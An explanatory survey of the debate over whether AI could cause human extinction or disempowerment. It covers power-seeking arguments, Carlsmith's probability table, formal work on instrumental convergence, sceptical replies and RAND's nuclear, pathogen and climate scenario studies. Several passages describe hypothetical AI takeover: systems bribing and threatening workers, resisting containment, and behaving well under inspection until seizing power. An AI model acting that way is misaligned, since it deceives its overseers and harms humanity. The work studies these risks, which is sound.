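# Could AI cause human extinction or disempowerment without human help?

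## The question and its three meanings

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone, or permanently take away humanity's influence over its own future, without anyone having wanted that result. Others think the idea is far-fetched. The worry is about as old as the computer. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes this passage with a similar warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

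Informed people now give very different answers. The estimates in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from September 2026, range from 99.99%, given by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to that of Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who calls the danger "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust." Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, puts it at 10% to 20%, but adds that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling."

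Part of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, which need not mean extinction. Axios noted that some people use "doom" to mean the death of everyone, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. People also mix up the causes. In *AI and the Red Lines of a Planet under Stress*, an opinion piece from October 2026, Pham complains that experts sometimes do not seem to be discussing the same kind of threat, and borrows a division from Hinton: bad actors who abuse AI, developers who test it carelessly, and AI that goes rogue. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to plan an attack is a serious problem, but that is a case of AI causing harm with human help.

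The rest of the disagreement concerns things nobody can yet observe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review produced with help from over 100 experts, trace it to three unknowns: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to turn those abilities against human control, and where people will use them. Gowers (2026), a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the advisory panel of a new mathematical institute for AI safety because he did not know how worried he should be. He describes the debate as layers of argument, rejoinder and counter-rejoinder, and admits that until recently his own objections came from the bottom layer.

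### Three endpoints, and a disaster that is none of them

In the preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three outcomes that public debate tends to treat as one. They assign no probability to any of them.

Human extinction is the death of every living human. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story about how this could happen, in which AI systems come to run an economy made entirely of robots and then strip the living world, including people, for fuel and building material. The paper's term "omnicide" is broader than extinction because it also covers events that kill almost everyone. A catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity leaves about 80 million people, and anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction still has to explain what happens to them.

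Irreversible collapse of civilization leaves people alive but permanently unable to rebuild. For example, a few million survivors might live in scattered farming villages, without the machines and skills of industry or any way to regain them. Permanence is difficult to establish because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. A claim of irreversible collapse therefore needs evidence about why recovery would remain impossible.

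Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over its future, even if people stay alive. People might be healthy and rich, and they might still vote, but the politicians they elect would approve whatever AI advisers recommend, and nobody would have a workable way to take the decisions back. If AI systems seize control against human wishes, it is usually called takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that "loss of control" typically refers to takeover by AI with the wrong goals. In gradual disempowerment, people lose control without any seizure, as AI replaces them step by step in the economy, the state and culture.

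Suppose a faulty AI system blacks out a continent's electricity grid for a month. Thousands of people die, engineers restore the supply, and governments rewrite the rules. This would be a terrible disaster, but it would not be any of the three endpoints. Even a catastrophe that killed billions would not count if the survivors could rebuild and still had a say in what came next. There may soon be plenty of evidence that AI can do great damage, but such evidence does not settle whether AI can cause any of the three endpoints.

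### Three meanings of "without human help"

The phrase "without human help" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that no person intends the outcome, that no person knowingly helps an AI system escape or overpower human control, or that the AI needs no human labour to keep running.

An AI system that manages a freight company might, because of a flaw in its training, pursue a goal that its developers never intended and that would eventually kill a great many people. It pays technicians to replace failed hardware and maintain the cooling, and they reasonably believe they have ordinary jobs. No human intends the disaster or knowingly helps cause it, but the system would stop if the technicians stayed home. Someone who worries about AI could correctly describe this as a catastrophe without human help, and a sceptic could correctly say that the machine depends on people every day.

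The literature also uses "unintentional" in two ways. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, apply it to any loss of control that humans do not intend, whatever the AI system is aiming at. Critch and Tsimerman use it only for cases in which no human or machine aims to kill. In their example, robots gradually become the main producers and consumers, solar panels become more profitable than crops, and most of the remaining people starve. Many of the humans foresee the harm and accept it for the sake of progress, but the deaths still count as unintentional because foreseeing a result is different from intending it.

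The story that ends with the robot economy is more instructive about labour. At first, AI systems run companies through human employees, because the law bars the systems from operating robots in public. One system bribes and frightens a worker into handing over computer code. A sizeable minority of humanity later sides with the machines in a war. The AI systems win, then build an economy that can run without people, and only then kill the survivors. No human in the story wants humanity to die out, but a great many knowingly help the AI systems, which depend on human labour almost to the end. Critch and Tsimerman present the story as a possibility to guard against, not a forecast. It still reveals a mistake in the simplest version of the dependence argument, because an AI system that needs people today could already be dangerous if it can end that need before killing them.

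### Agents, autonomy, misalignment and superintelligence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a robot. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent, but the same underlying model becomes one when it is set to work on broken software and can open files, run the code, read the errors and try again. Autonomy is the ability to act for long stretches without human direction. It comes in degrees and does not require free will.

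Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. Bengio and colleagues describe an example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, but nobody could have told this from its behaviour in training, because reaching that location always meant collecting the coin. Misalignment can also start with the instructions, when the goal people specify poorly reflects what they want.

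Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 definition lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. People arguing about extinction often assume superintelligence because it makes the reasoning easier, but Critch and Krueger think this assumes more than is necessary. They focus on whether a technology would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of humans could halt or reverse even if all of them agreed to try. They suggest that exceptional ability in a single area might be enough, whether in science and engineering, in manipulating nations, or in copying itself faster than people can respond. They compare the last of these to a virus, which can destroy an animal far cleverer than itself. The comparison works for intelligence but less well for resources, because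 a virus finds everything it needs inside its host, whereas software needs chips and electricity that somebody has to supply.

None of these definitions mentions consciousness. In a January 2025 discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, Gowers mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. In ordinary speech, "wanting" can mean either a felt desire or a steady tendency to steer towards some result. The coin agent reliably steered towards its spot, and there is no need to suppose that it felt anything. Only the steering matters for the danger, which is why Bengio and colleagues define deception and the other relevant capabilities purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects. Some sceptics accept this. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay whose title mocks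 the habit of putting a probability on catastrophe, doubts that AI systems act of their own volition but still holds that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage."

Hatred is unnecessary for a similar reason. People have wiped out many species by clearing land for farms and roads, mostly without ill will towards the animals. Critch and Krueger draw this parallel when they ask how humans would fare against an industrial expansion they could not resist.

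### The chain of claims

The case that AI could cause extinction without human intent is a chain of five claims, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. **A harmful goal arises.** Much of the support here is philosophical, above all the claim of instrumental convergence, which holds that very different goals make the same means useful, such as resources and continued operation. Laboratory tests can show that training produces goals nobody intended, as it did with the coin. They cannot show what a much more capable system would pursue.

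2. **The system can act on it.** This is the natural territory of laboratory tests and real incidents. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-copying and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase grades the quality of the evidence and gives no probability, and the studies cover models only up to mid-2025. None of the 19 scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use.

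3. **People fail to stop it.** Incidents show how quickly people notice trouble and what they do next, and scenario studies can ask which defences would have to give way. Failure might mean that people cannot stop the system. It might also mean that they could and never do, a possibility that Critch and Krueger allow for and that no test of an AI model can rule out, since it depends on governments and companies.

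4. **Everyone dies.** Here the evidence comes from biology, geography and scenario studies. Critch and Krueger argue that humans survive only within narrow limits of air, water, temperature and food, so that most large and unstoppable changes to the Earth would eventually kill us, much as most randomly chosen planets would. But nobody picks AI systems at random, and the two accept that the odds depend on how much care developers take. Vermeer, in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, takes the sceptical side in an article from 2025, and researchers at the policy institute RAND, where he works, have drawn up four requirements that an AI system would have to meet.

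5. **The AI survives, or does not need to.** Engineering facts about power, cooling and hardware bear on this claim, together with forecasts of self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with the physical industry to maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if all humans died. An AI system could also set off something fatal and then fail. A released pathogen goes on spreading after the data centres have gone dark.

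Reasonable people can reach very different estimates because the probabilities of the claims multiply. Someone who gives each claim a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, gets about 3% for the whole chain, while someone who gives each claim 90% gets 59%. These numbers are only an illustration, and they cover a single route to extinction when there may be several. The claims also shouldn't be treated as independent, because a more capable system would be better at acting on its goal, harder to stop and perhaps less dependent on people. Surveys of experts mostly report beliefs about the end of the chain, so it is hard to tell which claim the experts disagree about.

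Disempowerment requires less than extinction because nobody has to die. The argument for a takeover needs the first three claims and some reason to think that humans would lose power permanently. Gradual disempowerment does not require an AI with a harmful goal, and we can learn more about it from economic analysis of who still has work, income and bargaining power than from any test of deception.

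The two main objections are to different steps in the argument. One is that the argument requires AI systems to be implausibly autonomous, when real ones do what people build, prompt and permit them to do. The other is that AI could not outlive the people who run its power stations, cooling and hardware supply, because it physically depends on them.

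## Arguments that AI could seek power without anyone intending it

People who worry about AI taking power generally argue that power helps with almost any goal, much as money helps people with very different ambitions. On this view, a capable system with an ordinary aim could end up competing with people for control even if nobody designed it to seek power. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008. Bostrom gave it its standard form in a 2012 paper and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

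### Four premises

The argument begins with what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something a system pursues for its own sake. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, mentions a chess program built to lose. Making the program more intelligent makes it better at losing but does not change its goal to winning or reducing poverty.

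This means we can't assume that a very intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it, but it doesn't show that bad goals are likely. Carlsmith notes that intelligence and goals might still be strongly correlated in practice. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that a system trained for a task seems more likely to end up wanting to do that task than to have a goal picked at random from all possible goals.

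So the argument needs a second premise, that training does not reliably produce the goals developers intend. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is sceptical of the argument as a whole but accepts that training fails in this way to some degree. Developers may reward the wrong thing. An agent rewarded for minimizing the number of visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. Developers may also reward the right thing and still get the wrong goal, as with the coin agent. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but in a world full of keys it collected the keys and ignored the chests. In a more capable system, such mistakes might be hard to spot, because researchers still struggle to interpret what goes on inside these systems, and a system that aimed to disempower people would have good reason to hide that aim.

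The argument depends mostly on its third premise, instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists five means that would help with a wide range of goals: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. For example, a robot meant to fetch coffee has a reason to stay in operation, because it can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off. A system meant to make paperclips has a reason to stop anyone changing its goal, because a version with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that many if not all of these means are ways of having power, defined as the ability to influence what happens.

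Finally, the system has to be capable of gaining the power it has reason to want. Carlsmith suggests it could earn or steal money, break into computers, rent processors to run more copies of itself, pay or deceive people into working for it, or meddle in politics. He doesn't think it would necessarily succeed, because people and other AI systems would be trying to stop it, and laboratories and factories are hard to hide. He worries that such a system would actively resist efforts to contain it, whereas nuclear contamination is difficult to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup.

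Writers draw conclusions of very different strength from these premises. In *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment through AI* (2024), Leonard Dung argues that by 2100 people will be able to build AI that can disempower humanity, that incentives and poor coordination mean somebody will build it, and that some of it will be misaligned because alignment is hard and many groups will be trying. He argues that a misaligned system of this kind would then try to disempower humanity, because doing so is useful for so many goals.

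Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it. They say developers grow modern AI more than they design it, because training adjusts an enormous number of internal values until the system performs well, and nobody chooses the drives that result. They compare this to evolution, which favoured human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but produced a species that invented calorie-free sweeteners. The comparison makes it plausible that a trained system would have strange preferences. But the conclusion that everyone would die depends on a much stronger claim, the most demanding form of instrumental convergence, in which almost any strange preference would lead a superintelligence to take everything and leave people nothing to live on.

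### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, which is why he can multiply the six together.

| Premise, to come true by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
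| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
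| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is his own forecast of AI progress. The second is high because planning seems useful for so much of what people want from AI, though he gives a 20% chance that collections of specialized tools will do the work instead. The third was the hardest for him to think about. Developers in effect search for systems that behave well on a test, without directly controlling what those systems aim at, but training hard against every visible sign of power-seeking might help a lot. For the fourth, he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings but doubts that every company and government will heed them. The fifth is 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the loss of all human power.

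The 5% is a probability of disempowerment, which people could survive, so quoting it as the chance of human extinction is a mistake.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities move the total a lot. A reader who feels sure that people will build such systems by 2070 would raise the first premise from 65% to 100%, which brings the total to 7.9%. Doubling the third premise to 80% doubles the total to about 10%. Someone who thinks governments would almost always contain a trillion-dollar disaster, and so puts the fifth premise at 10%, gets 1.3%. Carlsmith's own low and high values for the premises give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% but left the six original figures in place. Raising the third and fifth premises from 40% to 60% would be enough, giving 11.6%.

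Yudkowsky criticizes this way of estimating more generally, calling it the multiple-stage fallacy. People rarely give any single claim a probability above 90%, so the more steps an argument has, the less likely its conclusion looks. At 90% each, three premises give 73%, six give 53% and ten give 35%, even if the underlying argument is the same and has only been divided into more steps. To estimate the fifth premise properly, you also have to picture a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and then ask what happens next. Most people probably picture something closer to the present world. And the conclusion can be true when a premise is false, because someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

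Carlsmith raises all three problems himself. As a partial check, he compressed the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he concedes that he was used to his first answer by then. He also replies, fairly, that estimating the conclusion directly hides how many things have to go wrong. The calculation is most useful for locating a disagreement, because two people who differ by a factor of ten can go down the table and find the row where their estimates diverge.

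### From useful to pursued

The arguments in the third and fourth rows rely heavily on instrumental convergence, which philosophers have recently examined closely. Gallow begins by arguing that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing, and that Bostrom's definition wrongly treats the two as equivalent. For example, being a billionaire might help Gallow get what he wants, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

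Thorstad also distinguishes wanting some power from pursuing it to an extreme degree. He is glad to be paid every month and could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Hardly anyone wants permanent control over humanity, yet the argument for disempowerment requires that a wide range of AI systems would pursue power to that degree. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are otherwise sympathetic to worries about extinction, make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power does not necessarily obliterate its rivals, because it may care at least a little about their people.

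Gallow uses mathematics to model what a superintelligent agent called Sia would choose if it were perfectly rational and we knew nothing about its desires. He gives every possible future a random score for how much Sia would like it, favouring no future in advance and making each score independent of the others. In this model, Sia is equally likely to choose either of any two options, so it is as likely to prefer hoarding resources to dancing as the reverse.

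When Sia has more than two options, it leans towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and lead to more choices later. Suppose it can choose freely between two prizes if it keeps its desires, but will certainly pick the first prize if it changes them. There are three possible endings, since it can keep its desires and take either prize, or change them and take the first. If each ending is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, it will keep its desires two times out of three. Or suppose someone offers it a different prize on each of ten days, and it can take only one. It will let the first go nine times out of ten, because its favourite is probably one of the others.

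Gallow finds no such tendency towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement in general. A preference for more choices can even work against survival. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and each time it survives it gets the same choice again. If its desires are random, Sia will usually play, because most of the possible futures follow from that option. Gallow also doubts that a future without people would offer an AI more choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on it. People might threaten Sia's plans or help them. For example, an AI that runs on electricity from human-run power stations has a reason to keep the staff alive. He concludes that the tendencies he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

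Gallow's result depends heavily on how he assigns the scores. Real preferences are not independent in this way, since someone who likes one future will usually like another that differs only in the colour of a curtain. Even if a single plan that begins with making money is no more likely to be the best than a single plan that doesn't, making money is still the most likely first move if nine out of ten possible plans begin with it. Responding to critics of a draft, Gallow agreed that his probabilities were the place to object and asked which ones they would use instead. The question is reasonable and nobody has a good answer, which is a problem both for those who find convergence obvious and for those who reject it.

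Even the tendency to keep one's goals is in dispute. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that rationality does not require it, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal and so isn't failing to do what its goals require.

Alexander Turner and colleagues took a different approach in 2021, and theirs became the best-known of the "power-seeking theorems". They model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. Thorstad, who had already criticized such proofs in a working paper called *What power seeking theorems do not show*, explains it with a small example. An agent can enter the left room, enter the right room or switch itself off. Each room contains several states to move between, while being off is a single state that it can never leave. The power of a state s is then

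Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from s onwards if it acts perfectly. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over all the rewards the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit.

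Turner and colleagues prove that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the choice leading to more options is more often the best one. For example, if an agent has four possible endings, one of which is being switched off, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward, the agent does best by staying on in three cases out of four.

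Thorstad's first objection is that the proof, which he doesn't dispute, concerns the wrong claim. He argues that avoiding shutdown matters if a system is already trying to disempower people, but isn't evidence that a system would try. Turner and colleagues do suggest that such agents would also gather resources at others' expense, but only as a conjecture.

He then replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count different sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland now has the most options, so by the same theorem most agents would go there and stay. If real systems would do this, the danger has an easy fix. But it seems much more likely that a sophisticated system would recognise that one sheep is much like another, in which case counting states, as the theorem does, is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

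Thorstad's last objection is to the random shuffling of values. He could harm an old lady who needs help crossing the road in many ways, and be kind to her in only a few. If his values were shuffled at random, he would probably harm her. But his values didn't form that way, and the number of ways to harm her doesn't make him more likely to do it. Whether the same is true of an AI system depends on its training, which the model leaves out.

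Thorstad is less convincing on the argument's second premise. He accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some extent, but some misalignment is harmless, such as slightly overvaluing green tea. He thinks that systems trained on a vast range of human writing interpret instructions far too well to make the gross errors of a game-playing agent. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours for research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can identify what people would find monstrous, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do because, as Thorstad says, a system with bad aims would be unlikely to reveal them.

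Tarsney thinks the sceptics have gone a little too far. He drops the assumption that an agent collects rewards from state to state and lets it have any preferences over final outcomes, so long as it isn't indifferent between all of them. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a chance attached to each. He proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random preferences is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as a large supply of money or computing power might, the agent will choose it with probability 1 and will accept at least some small risk to reach it.

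These results are weaker than they sound, because real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every case and still predict what a random agent will prefer. For example, with ten possible outcomes, one position might let an agent rule out any single outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, while another might let it raise the probability of any single outcome to 25% and leave the rest at about 8% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome will choose the first position, and an agent that only wants to bring one about will choose the second. Which position carries more power therefore depends on what the agent wants, which the results assume we don't know.

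Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is an important exception because it is at least as good as any other position, whatever the agent's preferences. Something close to absolute power is nearly as attractive. The theory therefore predicts more about a system that has a real chance of controlling everything, but it predicts little about one with many rivals of similar strength, which would have to sacrifice a lot to seek power and would probably fail. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, or defend the premise that alignment is hard. He also leaves open whether one agent's power must come at another's expense. For example, if each member of a group of friends would accept whatever pizza any of the others suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the order.

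Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and both can be right. Gallow finds no general tendency to survive. Tarsney finds that survival is better than destruction for almost any agent if surviving requires no sacrifice, since an agent that survives can always do nothing. Neither can determine by theory alone how much a particular system would have to give up to gain power in a particular situation, or how much it would care about what it did to people in the process.

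### The objection that AI has no wish to rule

LeCun's best-known reason for doubt is that intelligence doesn't by itself create a wish to dominate. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in 2019, argues that humans are social animals who evolved a drive for status because it helped our ancestors reproduce. Machines have no such history, so the article sees no reason to expect them to want to rule anyone unless somebody builds in that desire.

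LeCun and Zador explain why a machine would not want power for its own sake. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine may want power as a means to its goals. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even without pride or ambition, because it can't do its job if it is off. But this shows only that a system may have some reason to want some power. A robot whose only goal is to deliver one coffee has nothing to gain from world domination, and pursuing it would delay the delivery. In their conditional version of the argument, Sienicki and Sienicki say that whether power becomes useful depends on the system and the constraints on it.

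LeCun also has reasons that do not depend on machine psychology. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They found that LeCun expects AI to develop gradually, every attack to meet a countermeasure, and breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. For example, he expects that if an AI system tries to manipulate you, your own AI assistant will block it like a spam filter. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose reasoning the study compared, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast abilities will arrive and whether people can recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the study only covers what they chose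 to say. Its findings still fit with Tarsney's result, because the case for power-seeking is weakest in a world of many well-matched AI systems, which is the world LeCun expects.

Another version of the objection is that AI may not have goals at all. Gallow points out that plenty of technology does things for us without wanting anything, and asks why intelligent technology should be different. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an alternative from the researcher Eric Drexler, in which very advanced AI takes the form of many separate services instead of one agent with its own plans. This is a serious possibility, and roughly what Carlsmith's 20% on the second premise allows for. But people can also give AI goals deliberately. Tarsney notes that people already turn language models into agents, and expects more of this because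 a system that finishes a job by itself can replace paid labour. Some philosophers think such agents are easier to align than older kinds, since they receive their objectives in ordinary language. That would reduce the danger from their goals, but would not make them less autonomous.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer what may be the most practical form of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. A highly capable system can still lack access to a bank account, a factory or a weapon, and people decide what access it gets. They would focus mainly on keeping capability from turning into power, by limiting systems' permissions, monitoring them and maintaining ways to shut them down. They also think that a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to destroy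 the world to make paperclips would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

The early-failure argument weakens versions of the power-seeking argument that assume intelligence can achieve almost anything. Carlsmith accepts much of it. He expects accidents to lead to recalls, laws and perhaps bans, and notes that countries have held back from human cloning and built fewer nuclear power stations than they could have. But he argues that people may hand over power themselves. A company that restricts its AI gives up speed and usefulness that a less careful competitor keeps. A system could also gain great influence peacefully, by providing services that people are glad to buy. In the paperclip example, the early-failure argument helps rule out a system that misunderstands what people want, but does less to rule out one that understands perfectly well and has a different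 goal.

Many popular objections similarly rely on human intervention. Torben Swoboda and co-authors examined several in a 2025 philosophical analysis of popular arguments against AI existential risk. One is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing now. Even if true, this concerns what deserves attention, not whether AI could disempower anyone. A more relevant objection is that there will be many checkpoints on the way to a catastrophe, and people can step in at any of them. More checkpoints do give people more chances to intervene, but those chances are not independent. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system with long-term aims might have good reason to behave well for years after its release, until a bid for power was worth the risk. Such a system would pass every checkpoint for the same reason, so its owners might learn little more from ten clean inspections than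 from one. Researchers can test whether today's models behave differently when they appear to be under observation.

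## Scenario studies of whether AI could kill everyone

An AI system with the goal of killing everyone would need a way to kill people on every continent while they tried to survive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that discussions of a sudden loss of control usually focus on keeping AI from becoming superintelligent, or on aligning it before it does, and tend to offer few concrete scenarios. The paper's own model has just three steps, and a sceptic would mostly question the second: somebody develops a superintelligent AI, the AI makes biological weapons and drones, and humanity goes extinct.

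### RAND's three cases

In the May 2025 RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it. Vermeer explains that the team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They didn't count the collapse of society or the deaths of billions as extinction.

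One convincing scenario would refute a hypothesis like this, but failing to find one wouldn't prove it, because the team could have overlooked something. Because the hypothesis includes the word "conclusively", a scenario that only might work wouldn't refute it either. The conclusions about the individual cases are therefore more informative than whether the hypothesis was refuted.

The RAND team could find no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three routes the team considered: a government might deliberately give AI a part in nuclear decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain unauthorized control of the weapons. Vermeer expects some people to survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries, far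 more than any of these routes is likely to give it. He reasons that people are too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The meteor comparison is weaker than it looks, because a smaller amount of ash might also be enough. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of the research, supports RAND's conclusion better. It cites one model in which a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mainly because smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail, and a competing model that predicts much less soot. Even in the first model, around 3 billion people would survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken humanity's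 ability to deal with anything else.

RAND found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A death rate of 99.9999% would leave 8,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. RAND judged that an engineered disease could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, so the main obstacle is reaching everyone. Communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find and kill them separately. RAND could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

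Other researchers disagree widely about how likely engineered disease is to cause extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible path to extinction through a natural pandemic alone. He reports one assessment that the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens is "extremely low" and another, by the philosopher Toby Ord, that it is as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. Neither estimate is specifically about AI.

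RAND's third case, climate change, has the clearest physical route to extinction but the vaguest role for AI. Vermeer doesn't think that AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary global warming, because people could move as far as the poles. But some greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. He estimates that an amount smaller than the world's yearly output of plastic would make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the report calls this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of the hypothesis, but adds that it's unclear how AI would help bring it about. An AI would have to run chemical manufacturing on an enormous scale and hide it from international monitoring.

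Studying the three disasters separately probably understates the danger. The report says that a capable adversary might combine methods, and that survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. ÓhÉigeartaigh also finds combinations more plausible than a pathogen alone. If two disasters each spared one person in 10,000, and surviving the first didn't change the odds of surviving the second, the first would leave about 800,000 people and the second about 80. In practice, surviving the first would change those odds, but it's hard to know in which direction. The survivors would mostly be in remote or well-protected places, which would help them again, but they would also be hungrier, sicker and without hospitals.

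### The four requirements

RAND concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction and that lacking any one of them would defeat the attempt.

1. **An objective of extinction.** None of the three disasters would reach everyone by accident. A system that merely caused a war or an epidemic would have no reason to pursue the survivors.
2. **Control of key physical systems**, such as weapons or chemical plants. Without it, the AI would have a plan and no means of carrying it out.
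3. **The ability to win human help and stay hidden.** The preparations would need people's cooperation and would take time, so someone who understood them could raise the alarm.
4. **The ability to keep running without people.** Society would collapse before the last people died, and an AI that had lost its power supply couldn't finish the job.

However, Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes halting AI development over this risk, but he does not call the idea of extinction absurd.

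The first requirement, an objective of extinction, depends heavily on which disasters RAND chose. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that catastrophic risk does not require an explicit intention to harm humanity. This need not contradict RAND, whose claim is about nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases. RAND did not examine an economy of machines that slowly takes over the land people need for food, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story about solar panels and crops. Such an expansion would not need an objective of extinction, because it would reach isolated communities without any special effort to find them.

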